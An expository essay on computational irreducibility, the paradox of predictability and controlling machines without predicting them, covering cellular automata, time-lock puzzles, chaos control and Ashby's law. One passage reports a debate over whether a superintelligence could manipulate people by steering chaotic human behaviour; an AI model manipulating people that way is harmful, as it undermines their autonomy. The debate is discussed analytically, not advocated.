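The recent dispute is about whether the machine has to see the prediction. Victor Gijsbers argues that it doesn't, in an article that Takács summarises. If the machine can run the predictor's procedure, it can compute the prediction itself and do the opposite, even if the predictor never reveals anything or stands outside the physical universe. Gijsbers considers this the same construction as Turing's proof about halting, and the root of every version of the paradox of predictability. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) accepts that the example is technically correct but calls its conditions rather artificial. He also points out that some cases of the paradox contain nothing undecidable. The box with two bulbs seems to be such a case.

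Rummens is right about the box, but Gijsbers's version is more threatening to an observer, because keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the machine can work it out. To contradict the prediction, the machine has to finish the predictor's entire calculation and act on the result before its own deadline. If the calculation is too long for that, the machine runs out of time, as *g* did, and can't contradict the prediction.

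### A slightly more powerful outsider

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson objects that self-reference arguments may show that a machine can't predict itself, but to predict the machine, another party needs only slightly more computing power than it has. If that party keeps the prediction hidden from the machine until after the event, the machine can't use it to act differently.

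In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, the physicist David Wolpert restates his earlier proof that no physical computer can be sure of correctly predicting every external system's future before it happens, even if it is given the system's state. The result also applies to infinitely fast computers, and it doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. Wolpert describes it as meaning that no computer can be certain of "processing information faster than the universe does".

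Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's weather before it happens, and they are usually about right. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which is another worst-case result. Each computer fails at some prediction task, but that task may be very unlike the ones its owner cares about.

Lloyd and Wolpert both prove that every predictor fails on some machine or task. Showing that a particular machine is unpredictable would instead require proving that every predictor fails on that one machine. No deterministic machine meets this standard if the question is what it will output within a fixed number of steps, because a second copy with the same inputs will produce the same output. Rummens and Cuypers describe a single event that no predictor in its universe can predict correctly, but only by requiring the predictor to reveal its answer to a machine that will then make that answer wrong.

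Aaronson's sealed envelope also has a weakness. A prediction is worth money only if the observer acts on it, and the machine may detect the action. Rummens points out that people who try to use knowledge of the future secretly can give the prediction away through their dealings with the other party. A bettor can avoid this by leaving a sealed slip with a bookmaker and collecting after the race. But a trader who foresees that a trading program will buy a share at noon, and buys it first, may raise the price that the program reads and so change what it does.

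### The price of one run

An observer who has a deterministic machine's code, its present state and every input it will receive before an event can predict that event by loading a copy of the machine and running it. Krumm and Müller point out that the universal machines in standard textbooks work this way. Let *r* be the computing resources needed to load and run the copy once on the observer's equipment. An exact prediction never requires more than *r*, because the observer can always run the copy.

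Let V* be what the observer can expect to gain by acting on an exact prediction, and V₀, as before, what it can expect without one. If the copy finishes in time, the machine can pass the prediction half of the cost test only if

V* − V₀ ≤ *r*.

If the machine is computationally irreducible, predicting it exactly can't take much less computation than *r*, the amount needed for one run. Irreducibility can therefore raise the computation required from what a shortcut would need to what one run needs, but no higher. Irreducibility alone makes exact prediction not worth doing only if knowing the outcome in advance is worth less than the computation for a run, and even then a rough forecast may be worthwhile.

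For many programs, the cost of running a copy gives little protection against prediction. Suppose a server costs $2 an hour to rent and can do a billion table lookups a second. Computing the millionth row of Rule 30 takes about a trillion lookups, which would take about 17 minutes and cost 56 cents. A program that ran for a whole day on the same server would cost $48 to copy and run. If an observer would win $10,000 for correctly naming the program's yes-or-no output, and could otherwise only guess with even odds, an exact prediction would be worth $5,000. The program would have to run for about 104 days before a copy cost that much.

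The observer's computer may have different hardware from the machine's and need, say, ten instructions to imitate each of the machine's. Prediction then takes ten times as much computation, but on ordinary computers this multiple stays roughly the same however long the run is. The multiple can be far larger when predicting a physical object that nobody can copy. Syrakos mentions simulations of protein molecules that take many days to cover a few microseconds. At ten days of computing for ten microseconds of motion, the simulation is about 86 billion times slower than the protein.

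### When a copy isn't enough

If the stake justifies running a copy of the machine and an observer still can't predict what it will do, something other than irreducibility must be responsible. For instance, the copy may finish too late. On identical hardware with no head start, it finishes at the same moment as the original. An observer whose computer is 10% faster gains about two hours and eleven minutes on a machine that runs for a day, but less than a fifth of a second on Turing's two-second program. A head start is often easier to get than a faster computer. If a program will act at noon on inputs already in its memory, the observer can run a copy the night before.

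"Slightly more computing power" has to mean more speed here, and spending more money doesn't always increase speed. A cloud provider will rent out a thousand processors, but they help only if the work can be split into parts that run at the same time. A program that computes Rule 30 one cell at a time is easy to outrun because the cells in a row don't depend on each other. Someone with two million processors could compute a whole row at once and, apart from coordination delays, reach the millionth row about a million times sooner. As far as anyone knows, though, the rows have to be computed one after another. If a machine already does this kind of sequential work on the fastest processor available, nobody can get ahead of it without a head start, no matter how much is at stake.

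The observer may also lack information, as outsiders did about Turing's hidden program. Even an observer who has a machine's code and current state may not know what inputs will arrive before the event. If ten yes-or-no inputs remain, the observer can run a copy of the machine on all 1,024 combinations and look up the right one later. Twenty inputs require more than a million runs, and each further input doubles the number. A prediction that the machine will see is also an input, and no prediction shown to the box with two bulbs can come true.

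Finally, the question may cover more than one run. An engineer can find out what a valve controller will do with a given list of a thousand readings by running it once on that list. Checking whether any list of a thousand yes-or-no readings would open the valve by trying every case would take 2 to the power 1,000 runs, so the engineer needs a proof about the program instead. If the lists can be of any length, even trying cases forever might not settle the question, and Turing's result implies that no general method will settle it for every controller.

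## Finding out whether a particular machine has a shortcut

An observer who can copy a deterministic machine can predict it exactly by running the copy, so an exact prediction never needs more computation than one run. With a shortcut, it may need almost no computation. Finding a shortcut settles the question for that machine, but proving that it has none is much harder, because the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

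### An exact definition

Wolfram's description of irreducibility, that nobody can learn step *n* without going through every earlier step, is too strict if taken literally. A programmer could compute Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back at the end. This program would never produce Rule 30's earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a definition that allows for such disguises. The definition applies to any function *f* from whole numbers to whole numbers. For an automaton, *f*(*n*) can be row *n*, read as a binary number.

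- An enumerating machine is a Turing machine that, given *n*, computes *f*(*n*) and writes down *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order along the way. An efficient one is as fast as any other enumerating machine, ignoring constant factors.
- An approximation of an enumerating machine writes down other results, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. One fixed program must be able to convert each *r*ᵢ into *f*(*i*) in no more than about the average time between one value and the next.
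- The function is computationally irreducible if every Turing machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

In the example, *r*ᵢ is the row with its digits swapped, and the conversion swaps them back. (The 2011 paper set a tighter limit on the conversion time. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, loosened it, and explained that a tighter limit would leave too little time even to write down a row of an automaton.)

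It follows that no machine can compute an irreducible function faster than the efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. By the definition, any machine that computes *f* writes down *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. If it also ran the conversion program after each one, it would write down *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, which would make it an enumerating machine. The conversions would lengthen the calculation by a constant factor at most, and no enumerating machine is faster than the efficient one, so the original machine can't be faster by more than a constant factor.

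Computational irreducibility is defined for an endless series of questions, not a single one. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any one result simply prints it. For example, a one-line program that prints either "yes" or "no" can correctly answer whether a machine will output yes at noon tomorrow, but the observer has to know which of the two to write.

Even an irreducible function may be easy to predict much of the time. Zwirn calls a function strongly irreducible if the condition holds for every *n*, and irreducible if it holds for infinitely many. His example of a function that is irreducible but not strongly so takes its odd-numbered values from a strongly irreducible function, while its even-numbered values are all 1. Anyone can predict half of its values immediately.

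The definition also ignores constant factors, because a Turing machine with more than one tape can handle several symbols at once and so do the same work in a tenth or a hundredth of the steps, plus the time it takes to read the input. But constant factors affect what observers pay. In the yes/no example, where an exact forecast was worth $50 and a run cost $60, a method ten times faster would make the forecast worth buying.

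Nobody has yet proved that any function meets the definition. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, calls the existence of irreducible functions an open mathematical problem. Krumm and Müller add that it isn't clear how many functions satisfy the definition, because it involves so many choices of detail.

### Rule 90, which has a shortcut

In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. From a single 1, it produces this:

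```
Start    0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
Step 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
Step 2   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
Step 3   0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
Step 4   0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
Step 5   0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0
Step 6   1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Over hundreds of rows this grows into an intricate pattern of triangles inside triangles. But Rule 90 follows Pascal's triangle, in which every number is the sum of the two above it, and records only whether each number is odd or even. The entries of Pascal's triangle are the binomial coefficients C(*t*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* things from *t*. At step *t*, the cell *x* places to the right of the centre is 1 if *t* + *x* is even and C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2) is odd. For example, the centre cell at step 6 is 0 because C(6, 3) = 20, which is even.

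C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when *k*, written in binary, has no 1 in a place where *t* has a 0, so an observer doesn't need to calculate the coefficient itself. For example, C(6, 3) is even because 3 (011) has a 1 in the last place, where 6 (110) has a 0. An observer can therefore find any cell in the millionth row by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers. Computing the rows one by one would take about a trillion table lookups.

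The shortcut works from any starting row because the patterns that grow from separate 1s add together, and a cell is 1 if an odd number of those patterns have a 1 there. One million has seven 1s in binary, so each cell in the millionth row depends on only 2^7, or 128, cells of the starting row.

Rule 90 looks random when started from a random row. Wolfram sorted automata by appearance into four classes. Rules in the third class seem random, and those in the fourth mix randomness with repetition. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) gives Rule 90 as his example of the third class, and says Wolfram claimed that nobody can predict rules in the last two classes without simulating them. If Wolfram did claim this, Rule 90 is a counterexample, because it can be predicted without simulation.

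### Rule 110, which can compute anything

In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal. His construction was extremely slow, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster one, which allowed them to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. The prediction problem here is to find the value of a given cell after *t* steps from a given starting row. If a very large number of processors could solve it in a time that grew only as a power of the number of digits in *t*, every problem in P would have a similar speed-up. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

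With a speed-up of that kind, a million steps might take about 400 rounds of parallel work. P-completeness does not rule out a method that takes a thousand rounds, or one that reduces the total work from a trillion lookups to a billion. It also concerns only exact answers and worst-case starting rows, so there may be an excellent shortcut for the pattern that grows from a single 1.

The sources disagree about whether Rule 110 is irreducible because they define the term differently. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld call it the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible, inferring this from its universality. Zwirn, writing later, says that the proof is still missing. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld explain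 that they treat "irreducible" and "undecidable" as interchangeable for lack of a better choice. Rule 110 is undecidable in the sense that no program can answer every question about its unlimited future. An observer who wants to know about a particular step needs Zwirn's stricter definition, and whether Rule 110 meets it is still an open question.

### Rule 30, about which little is known

Nobody has even proved that Rule 30 is universal. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three open questions about the column of cells below the initial 1. He asked whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in it on average, and whether computing its *n*th cell takes work at least proportional to *n*.

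The last question is the one that matters for prediction. A yes would rule out a shortcut like Rule 90's, in which the work grows with the number of digits in *n*, but it would not rule out every shortcut. Simulation takes roughly *n*² lookups to reach the *n*th cell, and a yes would still allow a method that took only *n* operations. For the millionth cell, that method would take about a millionth of the work of computing all the rows.

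### Why there are so few proofs

The diagonal argument can prove that predicting a machine takes a lot of computation if the machine is built to contradict its predictor. Zwirn and Delahaye also use it to show that a universal Turing machine can't be made much faster on all its programs. If it could, every machine it simulates would speed up too, including some for which Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem rules this out. The argument doesn't apply to Rule 30, because Rule 30 wasn't designed to contradict a predictor.

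Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function with *n* yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output needs a circuit of simple logic gates whose size grows exponentially with *n*. This is because there are far more such functions than small circuits. But his proof doesn't give an example of a function that needs such a large circuit. For functions that people can describe explicitly and whose answers are easy to check, the best general lower bound anyone had proved by 2022 was about 3.1*n* gates. For a thousand inputs that is 3,100 gates, many times fewer than even a cheap chip has.

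Zwirn also has to restrict his theory to functions that have a fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some functions have none, because for every program that computes them there is another that is much faster. Those functions are artificial, and most specialists doubt that natural ones behave this way.

### A shortcut that only the builder knows

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until someone has done a chosen amount of computing. The builder multiplies two large secret primes to get *n*. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by *n* each time. After *t* squarings, the result unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors help little.

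The builder can skip almost all of this. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that *n* is 77, and *t* is 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The builder subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, 6 and 10, to get 60. Ten squarings of 2 give 2 to the power 1,024, and for this *n* only the remainder of the exponent on division by 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2 to the power 4 is 16. (With numbers this small, the solver would soon notice that the values repeat.)

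Rivest published a full-sized puzzle, LCS35, in 1999. It used an *n* of about 600 digits and required nearly 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Someone who knew the prime factors of *n* would need about two thousand squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. Another team, using specialised chips, was on course to finish a few weeks later after two months of computing.

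The squaring process is reducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, because a program containing the two primes would predict every step quickly. The definition requires only that such a program exist, whereas the cost test requires that the observer can obtain it. Before 2019, LCS35 could therefore be completely predictable to Rivest but effectively free of nearly everyone else. Outsiders could only assume that no shortcut was within their reach, because nobody has proved that recovering the primes is hard or that there is no other way to skip ahead.

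### Predicting blocks of cells

An observer who can't find an exact shortcut may still find one that gives up some detail. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. They call it coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description by one that keeps only some large-scale features. In the shorter of their two papers, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata, as follows:

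1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells. There are 2 to the power *N* possible blocks.
2. Run the automaton for *N* steps from every possible starting pattern of three adjacent blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. The result is a rule for blocks that loses no information.
3. Choose a way of merging the block types, so that several of them share one symbol. This is where detail disappears.
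4. Check that the merged symbols obey a rule of their own. Whenever two sets of three blocks look the same after merging, the blocks that they produce must also look the same. If the check fails, try another merger or another *N*.

If the check succeeds, merging first and then running the coarse rule gives exactly the same result as running the full simulation and then merging. Each coarse step replaces *N* original steps.

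Rule 146, for example, looks random. A cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three, counting 111 as 1 and every other block as 0. The merged symbols follow Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This works because Rule 146 can produce three 1s in a row only from five 1s in a row, which is easy to check by hand. A solid stretch of 1s therefore shrinks from both ends, and an observer can tell from its length how long it will last, without running a simulation.

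The forecast is exact, but it has little use beyond questions about which blocks are solid (111). In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111, and the longest unbroken run of such blocks among a million is likely to be six or seven. A run of seven disappears after four coarse steps, or 12 steps of Rule 146. After that, the coarse description almost certainly stays all 0s.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their variants under mirror reflection and the exchange of 0s and 1s. The two physicists didn't know whether there is some deep reason these rules can't be coarse-grained or whether their computers were too slow. The number of ways to label the block types 0 or 1 grows very quickly, from 65,536 with blocks of four cells to about four billion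 with blocks of five and about 18 billion billion with blocks of six.

Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. They labelled the block 01010 as 1 and the other 31 blocks of five cells as 0. Rule 110 never creates the pattern 01010, so it can appear only in the starting row. Rule 110 is a universal computer, yet the coarse rule correctly predicts for all time that this pattern won't come back. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this result trivial. They also found ways to merge block types that keep most of the detail. With blocks of six cells, they could remove only one of the 64 types, and with blocks of 11, they could remove 463 of 2,048.

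The count of 240 is weak evidence that complex machines have useful approximate shortcuts, because it includes forecasts that hardly any observer would want. The longer paper argues that a coarse description almost certainly exists for any automaton if the blocks are large enough, because rules at large scales tend to be simple. But an observer would still have to find that description and care about the information it keeps.

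### Unpredictable by what standard?

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the coarse-graining results to argue against drawing any conclusion about predictability from irreducibility. He says irreducibility guarantees only that prediction will fail to meet the highest possible standards, which require it to work in all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. Scientists never meet those standards, yet they call many things predictable.

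Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways of making irreducibility precise. A definition based on the halting problem has the usual limits of a worst-case result. One based on how fast the work grows, such as Zwirn's, covers only what happens in the long run. He compares programs that count bacteria which double every generation. One adds the bacteria individually and needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for *n* generations. Another does work that grows only in proportion to *n*, but it wastes a lot of time on each generation. The first program is impractical for large *n*, but it finishes sooner for up to about ten generations.

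When a problem seems to require an astronomical amount of work, the difficulty often lies in getting an exact answer. By one estimate, a computer that used every atom in the universe would take 10⁶² centuries to find the shortest round trip through 100 towns. But there are fast methods for finding a somewhat longer trip, including one from the 1970s that guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest for ordinary distances.

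Prediction therefore comes in degrees, and Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. For each forecast, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If two forecasters each get six out of ten rainy days right, one who always claims to be 60% sure averages 0.48, and one who always claims to be 90% sure averages 0.66. Saying 50% every day would score 0.5, so the overconfident forecaster does worse than someone with no information. An observer can score a rough method for predicting a machine in the same way, by comparing the method's forecasts with a sample of the machine's outputs, much as people who test AI models estimate failure rates from samples.

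He argues against a theory of emergence. A feature of a whole system is emergent if it seems new and unpredictable even to someone who knows all about the parts. Philosophers struggle to say whether emergence is anything more than our own surprise. Mark Bedau proposed that a feature is weakly emergent if nobody can derive it except by simulation, citing Wolfram's irreducibility as the reason. Philippe Huneman added that the system must also show stable regularities on a larger scale. On both accounts, emergence would be a fact about the system that no future insight could remove.

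Tabatabaei Ghomi replies with a dilemma. If the defenders insist on perfect prediction, every natural process is unpredictable because measurements are never exact, so calling a process "emergent" no longer distinguishes it from any other. If they accept a looser standard, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction will fail, and their theory no longer rests on a property of the system itself.

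He is right that irreducibility alone doesn't rule out a good approximation. But the first half of the dilemma is much weaker for digital machines than for the weather. Nobody has to measure a digital machine's state to endless decimal places, and exact prediction of such machines is routine. We can predict Rule 90 exactly a million steps ahead with very little computation. If Rule 30 turned out to be irreducible, the standard of exact prediction would separate the two rules, which is what Bedau needs. Some predictions are also useful only if they are exact. For example, a forecast that gets nine of a password's ten characters right won't open the account.

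Bedau and Huneman also have a possible reply to the second half, but it requires an extra assumption. Cryptographers commonly assume that someone who doesn't know the primes, and hasn't had time for all *t* squarings, can't tell the final number in a time-lock puzzle from one picked at random in the same range and of the same type. If so, a rough forecast is as hopeless as an exact one. A process could then be unpredictable even by a loose standard, for reasons that don't depend on how clever the observer is. But this property is stronger than irreducibility, and it is unproved even for time-lock puzzles, which people designed to have it. For a brain or an economy, the defenders would need separate evidence that rough forecasts fail, and people make rough forecasts of both with some success.

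Bedau has also suggested that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by how much computation a simulation needs, and conceded that the amount depends on how one describes the system and counts the steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes this as a sign that the measure is arbitrary, but it is less arbitrary than he suggests. The choice of computer does matter, since checking whether a word of *l* letters reads the same backwards takes about *l*² steps on a Turing machine with one tape and about *l* on a machine with two. But Zwirn and Delahaye cite a widely accepted thesis that times on all reasonable kinds of computer are related by fixed powers. So a change of computer might turn *l* into *l*², but it won't turn work that grows with the number of digits in *t* into work that grows with *t* itself, which is the difference between having Rule 90's shortcut and having none.

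In his own account of emergence, Zwirn regards irreducibility as the objective part and surprise as the subjective part. A being that could run several thousand steps of an automaton in its head would be surprised by fewer things than we are, but this ability would not create a shortcut for an irreducible process.

### Complicated appearances and failed searches

Langton's ant shows that people can be wrong when they infer irreducibility from the look of a machine's behaviour, as they often do. The ant moves on a grid of white and black squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, and either way it changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps from a white grid, its path looks random. Then it starts to build a straight road, repeating the same 104 steps for ever. Someone who had watched only the first 9,000 steps would have had no reason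 to expect the road. An observer who wants the ant's position after a million steps can simulate the first 11,000, add the displacement from 9,509 repeats, and simulate the remaining 64.

Whether a process looks irreducible also depends on how the problem is presented. Zwirn describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible.

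Experts can make this mistake too. Zwirn and Delahaye's 2011 list of candidates for irreducibility included Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the *n*th prime number. The last two don't belong there, because both have shortcuts. To get 2 to the power 1,000, one can square 2 to the power 500 and skip everything in between. Writing out all thousand powers takes about 150,000 digits, while the answer has 302. With fast multiplication, the shortcut's advantage grows with the power. Mathematicians can likewise count the primes below a limit without listing them, which lets them find the *n*th prime without finding all the earlier ones. In a 2013 paper, Zwirn acknowledged that computing a power of 3 requires only some of the earlier powers, and proposed other candidates.

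A failed search for a shortcut also doesn't prove that none exists. The 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no shortcut include Rule 154 and its variants, which belong to Wolfram's second class. The two physicists themselves say that a short run is enough to work out the long-term behaviour of rules in that class. They searched for only one kind of approximation, with small blocks, so a rule they found no shortcut for may still have one of another kind. Tabatabaei Ghomi makes a similar point about the pendulum. Before trigonometry, nobody could have written the formula that gives its position at any time, and following each swing might have seemed the only way to find it.

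A failed search matters under the cost test because the test covers only available methods. If a competent search has found no shortcut, and searching further would take more resources than an observer's stake justifies, the machine can be effectively free of that observer's predictions even if a shortcut exists.

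## Controlling a machine without predicting it

An observer who gives up on predicting a machine may still be able to control it. The cost test prices prediction and control separately because either can be cheap when the other is expensive:

| | Cheap to control | Expensive or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to predict** | Turing's three-position wheel, which has a lever that holds it still | A solar eclipse |
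| **Expensive or impossible to predict** | The order of a shuffled pack of cards, which anyone can sort | The weather a month from now |

### Feedback

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again. It doesn't need to predict the weather or who will leave a window open, because it responds to the temperature whatever the cause. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control. Open-loop control, such as a heater on a timer, leaves out the measurement.

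Feedback can also work on a machine that may be computationally irreducible. In Rule 30, nobody knows a shortcut for computing the centre column, the cells below the initial 1. Suppose an observer wants the centre cell to stay at 0 and may change only the cell to its left. When the centre cell is 0, Rule 30 keeps it at 0 if its two neighbours are equal and turns it to 1 if they differ. The observer can therefore keep it at 0 by copying the right neighbour's value into the left neighbour before every step. This takes one comparison and at most one change per step, and the observer doesn't have to work out the rest of the row.

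### Steering a chaotic system

Chaotic systems magnify small errors so quickly that long forecasts fail even for someone who knows the equations. A standard example is the logistic map, in which each number *x* between 0 and 1 determines the next:

*x*′ = *r* · *x*(1 − *x*)

The number *r* is an adjustable setting. At *r* = 3.9, *x* jumps around without settling down. If *x* landed exactly on the fixed point, at about 0.7436, it would stay there, but this point is unstable. When *x* misses it by a small amount, the next value misses by about 1.9 times as much on the other side.

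Over a long run, an error in *x* grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step on average. An observer who measures *x* to within a ten-thousandth loses track of it after about 14 steps, and one who measures it to within a billionth loses track after about 37. A forecast a thousand steps ahead would need a starting value with more than 200 correct decimal places. (The obstacle here is measurement, not computation.)

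Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed changes to a setting can hold a chaotic system in a chosen pattern. Suppose *x* is 0.7486, which is 0.005 above the fixed point, and the controller can change *r* for a single step:

| Setting for this step | Next value of *x* | Distance from 0.7436 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 3.9 (no change) | 0.7340 | 0.0096 |
| *r* = 3.95 | 0.7434 | 0.0002 |

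A short calculation gives the size of the change. If *x* is too high by a small amount *d*, and the controller raises *r* by δ, the next value is too high by about −1.9*d* + 0.19δ. The error cancels when δ is about 10*d*, which is 0.05 in the example. At the following step *x* is about 0.0002 too low, so the controller sets *r* about 0.002 below 3.9. This shrinks the error to about two millionths.

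A real sensor would limit this precision. If the sensor measures *x* to within a ten-thousandth, the controller can hold *x* within about 0.0002 of the fixed point for as long as the sensor keeps measuring. The same sensor allows a forecast of only about 14 steps.

An experimenter can use the method without knowing the system's equations, by recording its behaviour, finding a cycle that it almost repeats from time to time, and measuring how small changes in the setting shift that cycle. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles, and the controller can pick the one that performs best and switch to another later. Ott and colleagues point out that small changes to a system with one stable cycle can alter that cycle only slightly, so a large improvement may require an expensive redesign. Chaos can therefore make control less expensive, even though it makes forecasting harder.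 Later in 1990, experimenters used the method on a physical system and switched it between two cycles at will.

The controller has to wait until *x* is close to the fixed point before it can start. If *r* can change by at most 0.05, the corrections work only when *x* is within 0.005 of that point. Getting there would take about 100 steps on average if *x* visited all values between 0 and 1 equally often, and longer if *r* could change less. Noise can also push *x* out of this range, and the controller then has to wait again. If this happens often, the method is useless. The method doesn't apply directly to Hamiltonian systems, such as idealised planets that lose no energy to friction, though *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends it to them.

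### The pinball dispute

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) argues that chaos limits the skill of even an arbitrarily intelligent player. In its idealised game, a ball bounces without friction between three discs that are 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart. Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by at least five. An error the size of an atom therefore grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc, and nobody can predict the ball's path any further. Heninger concluded that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that does consistently well.

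The calculation seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Heninger himself says that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He took this as evidence that chaos limits skill. Commenters on the essay replied that control usually works this way, and that experts can keep a ball in play for a very long time.

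Feedback would help even between the discs. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after each bounce, using a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player could measure and correct again. Without the nudges, a player with the same camera couldn't predict the ball's path past the fourth bounce.

The companion essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) suggested that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate. One commenter replied that chaotic systems are "steerable", because someone who knows their state and dynamics can redirect them with very little force. Another objected that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it. A third pointed out that the controller has to keep steering a chaotic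 system, because the system stops doing what the controller wants once contact is lost.

The objection about prediction is correct for a single step, because steering the logistic map requires a rough estimate of how a change in *r* will affect the next value of *x*. It doesn't require a forecast of where *x* would have gone in a thousand steps if left alone. Successful control also makes the system's distant future predictable, because it keeps *x* near 0.7436.

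Some commenters on the pinball essay disagreed about whether prediction and control are duals or unrelated. Duality has an exact meaning in control theory. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that, for linear systems, the equations for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements have the same form as those for steering it optimally. This connects control with knowledge of the present state, but it doesn't imply that control and long-range forecasting are equally hard.

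### How much a controller must be able to do and see

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which he called the law of requisite variety. Imagine that one of three disturbances strikes a machine. The controller sees which one it is and chooses a response, and the table gives the outcome:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
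|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Disturbance 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Disturbance 3 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

A controller with all three responses can always obtain *a*. With only responses 1 and 2, it can't obtain *a* after disturbance 2, and with only response 1, it can't influence the outcome. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*.

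Ashby's law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances always need different responses to produce the same result. Many real controls break this assumption. A thick wall, for example, keeps the room behind it calm through thousands of different gusts with a single response. A controller therefore needs only enough responses to handle the differences that matter to the observer, and the law doesn't require it to be as complicated as the machine. A thermostat, for instance, needs only two responses.

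A controller also has to find out which disturbance it faces. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much it can achieve with what it observes. They measure uncertainty in bits. If a machine is equally likely to be in any of *n* states, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, so halving the number of possible states removes one bit. Their result is

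Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*.

Δ*H*(closed) is the uncertainty that a controller removes using observation, Δ*H*(open) is the most that the same actions could remove without it, and *I* is the number of bits the controller learns about the machine's state. Each bit learned lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. In a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that Δ*H*(open) must be the best result over every possible starting distribution, because an observation may leave the controller with a distribution on which its actions remove more uncertainty than they would have at the start.

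Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't observe the switch, neither action reduces the uncertainty. A perfect sensor provides one bit of information, which lets the controller turn the switch off every time. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time provides only about 0.53 bits, and the switch ends up off 90% of the time. A reset button that turns the switch off from either position would remove the full bit of uncertainty without any observation.

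A chaotic system creates new uncertainty at every step, so the controller has to keep observing. Near the fixed point of the logistic map at *r* = 3.9, errors grow 1.9-fold per step, so holding *x* there requires at least log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits of information per step. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the map at *r* = 3.7825 and applied the control method of Ott and colleagues from step 50 to step 150. The method kept *x* close to its fixed point, and the instability returned as soon as they turned the control off.

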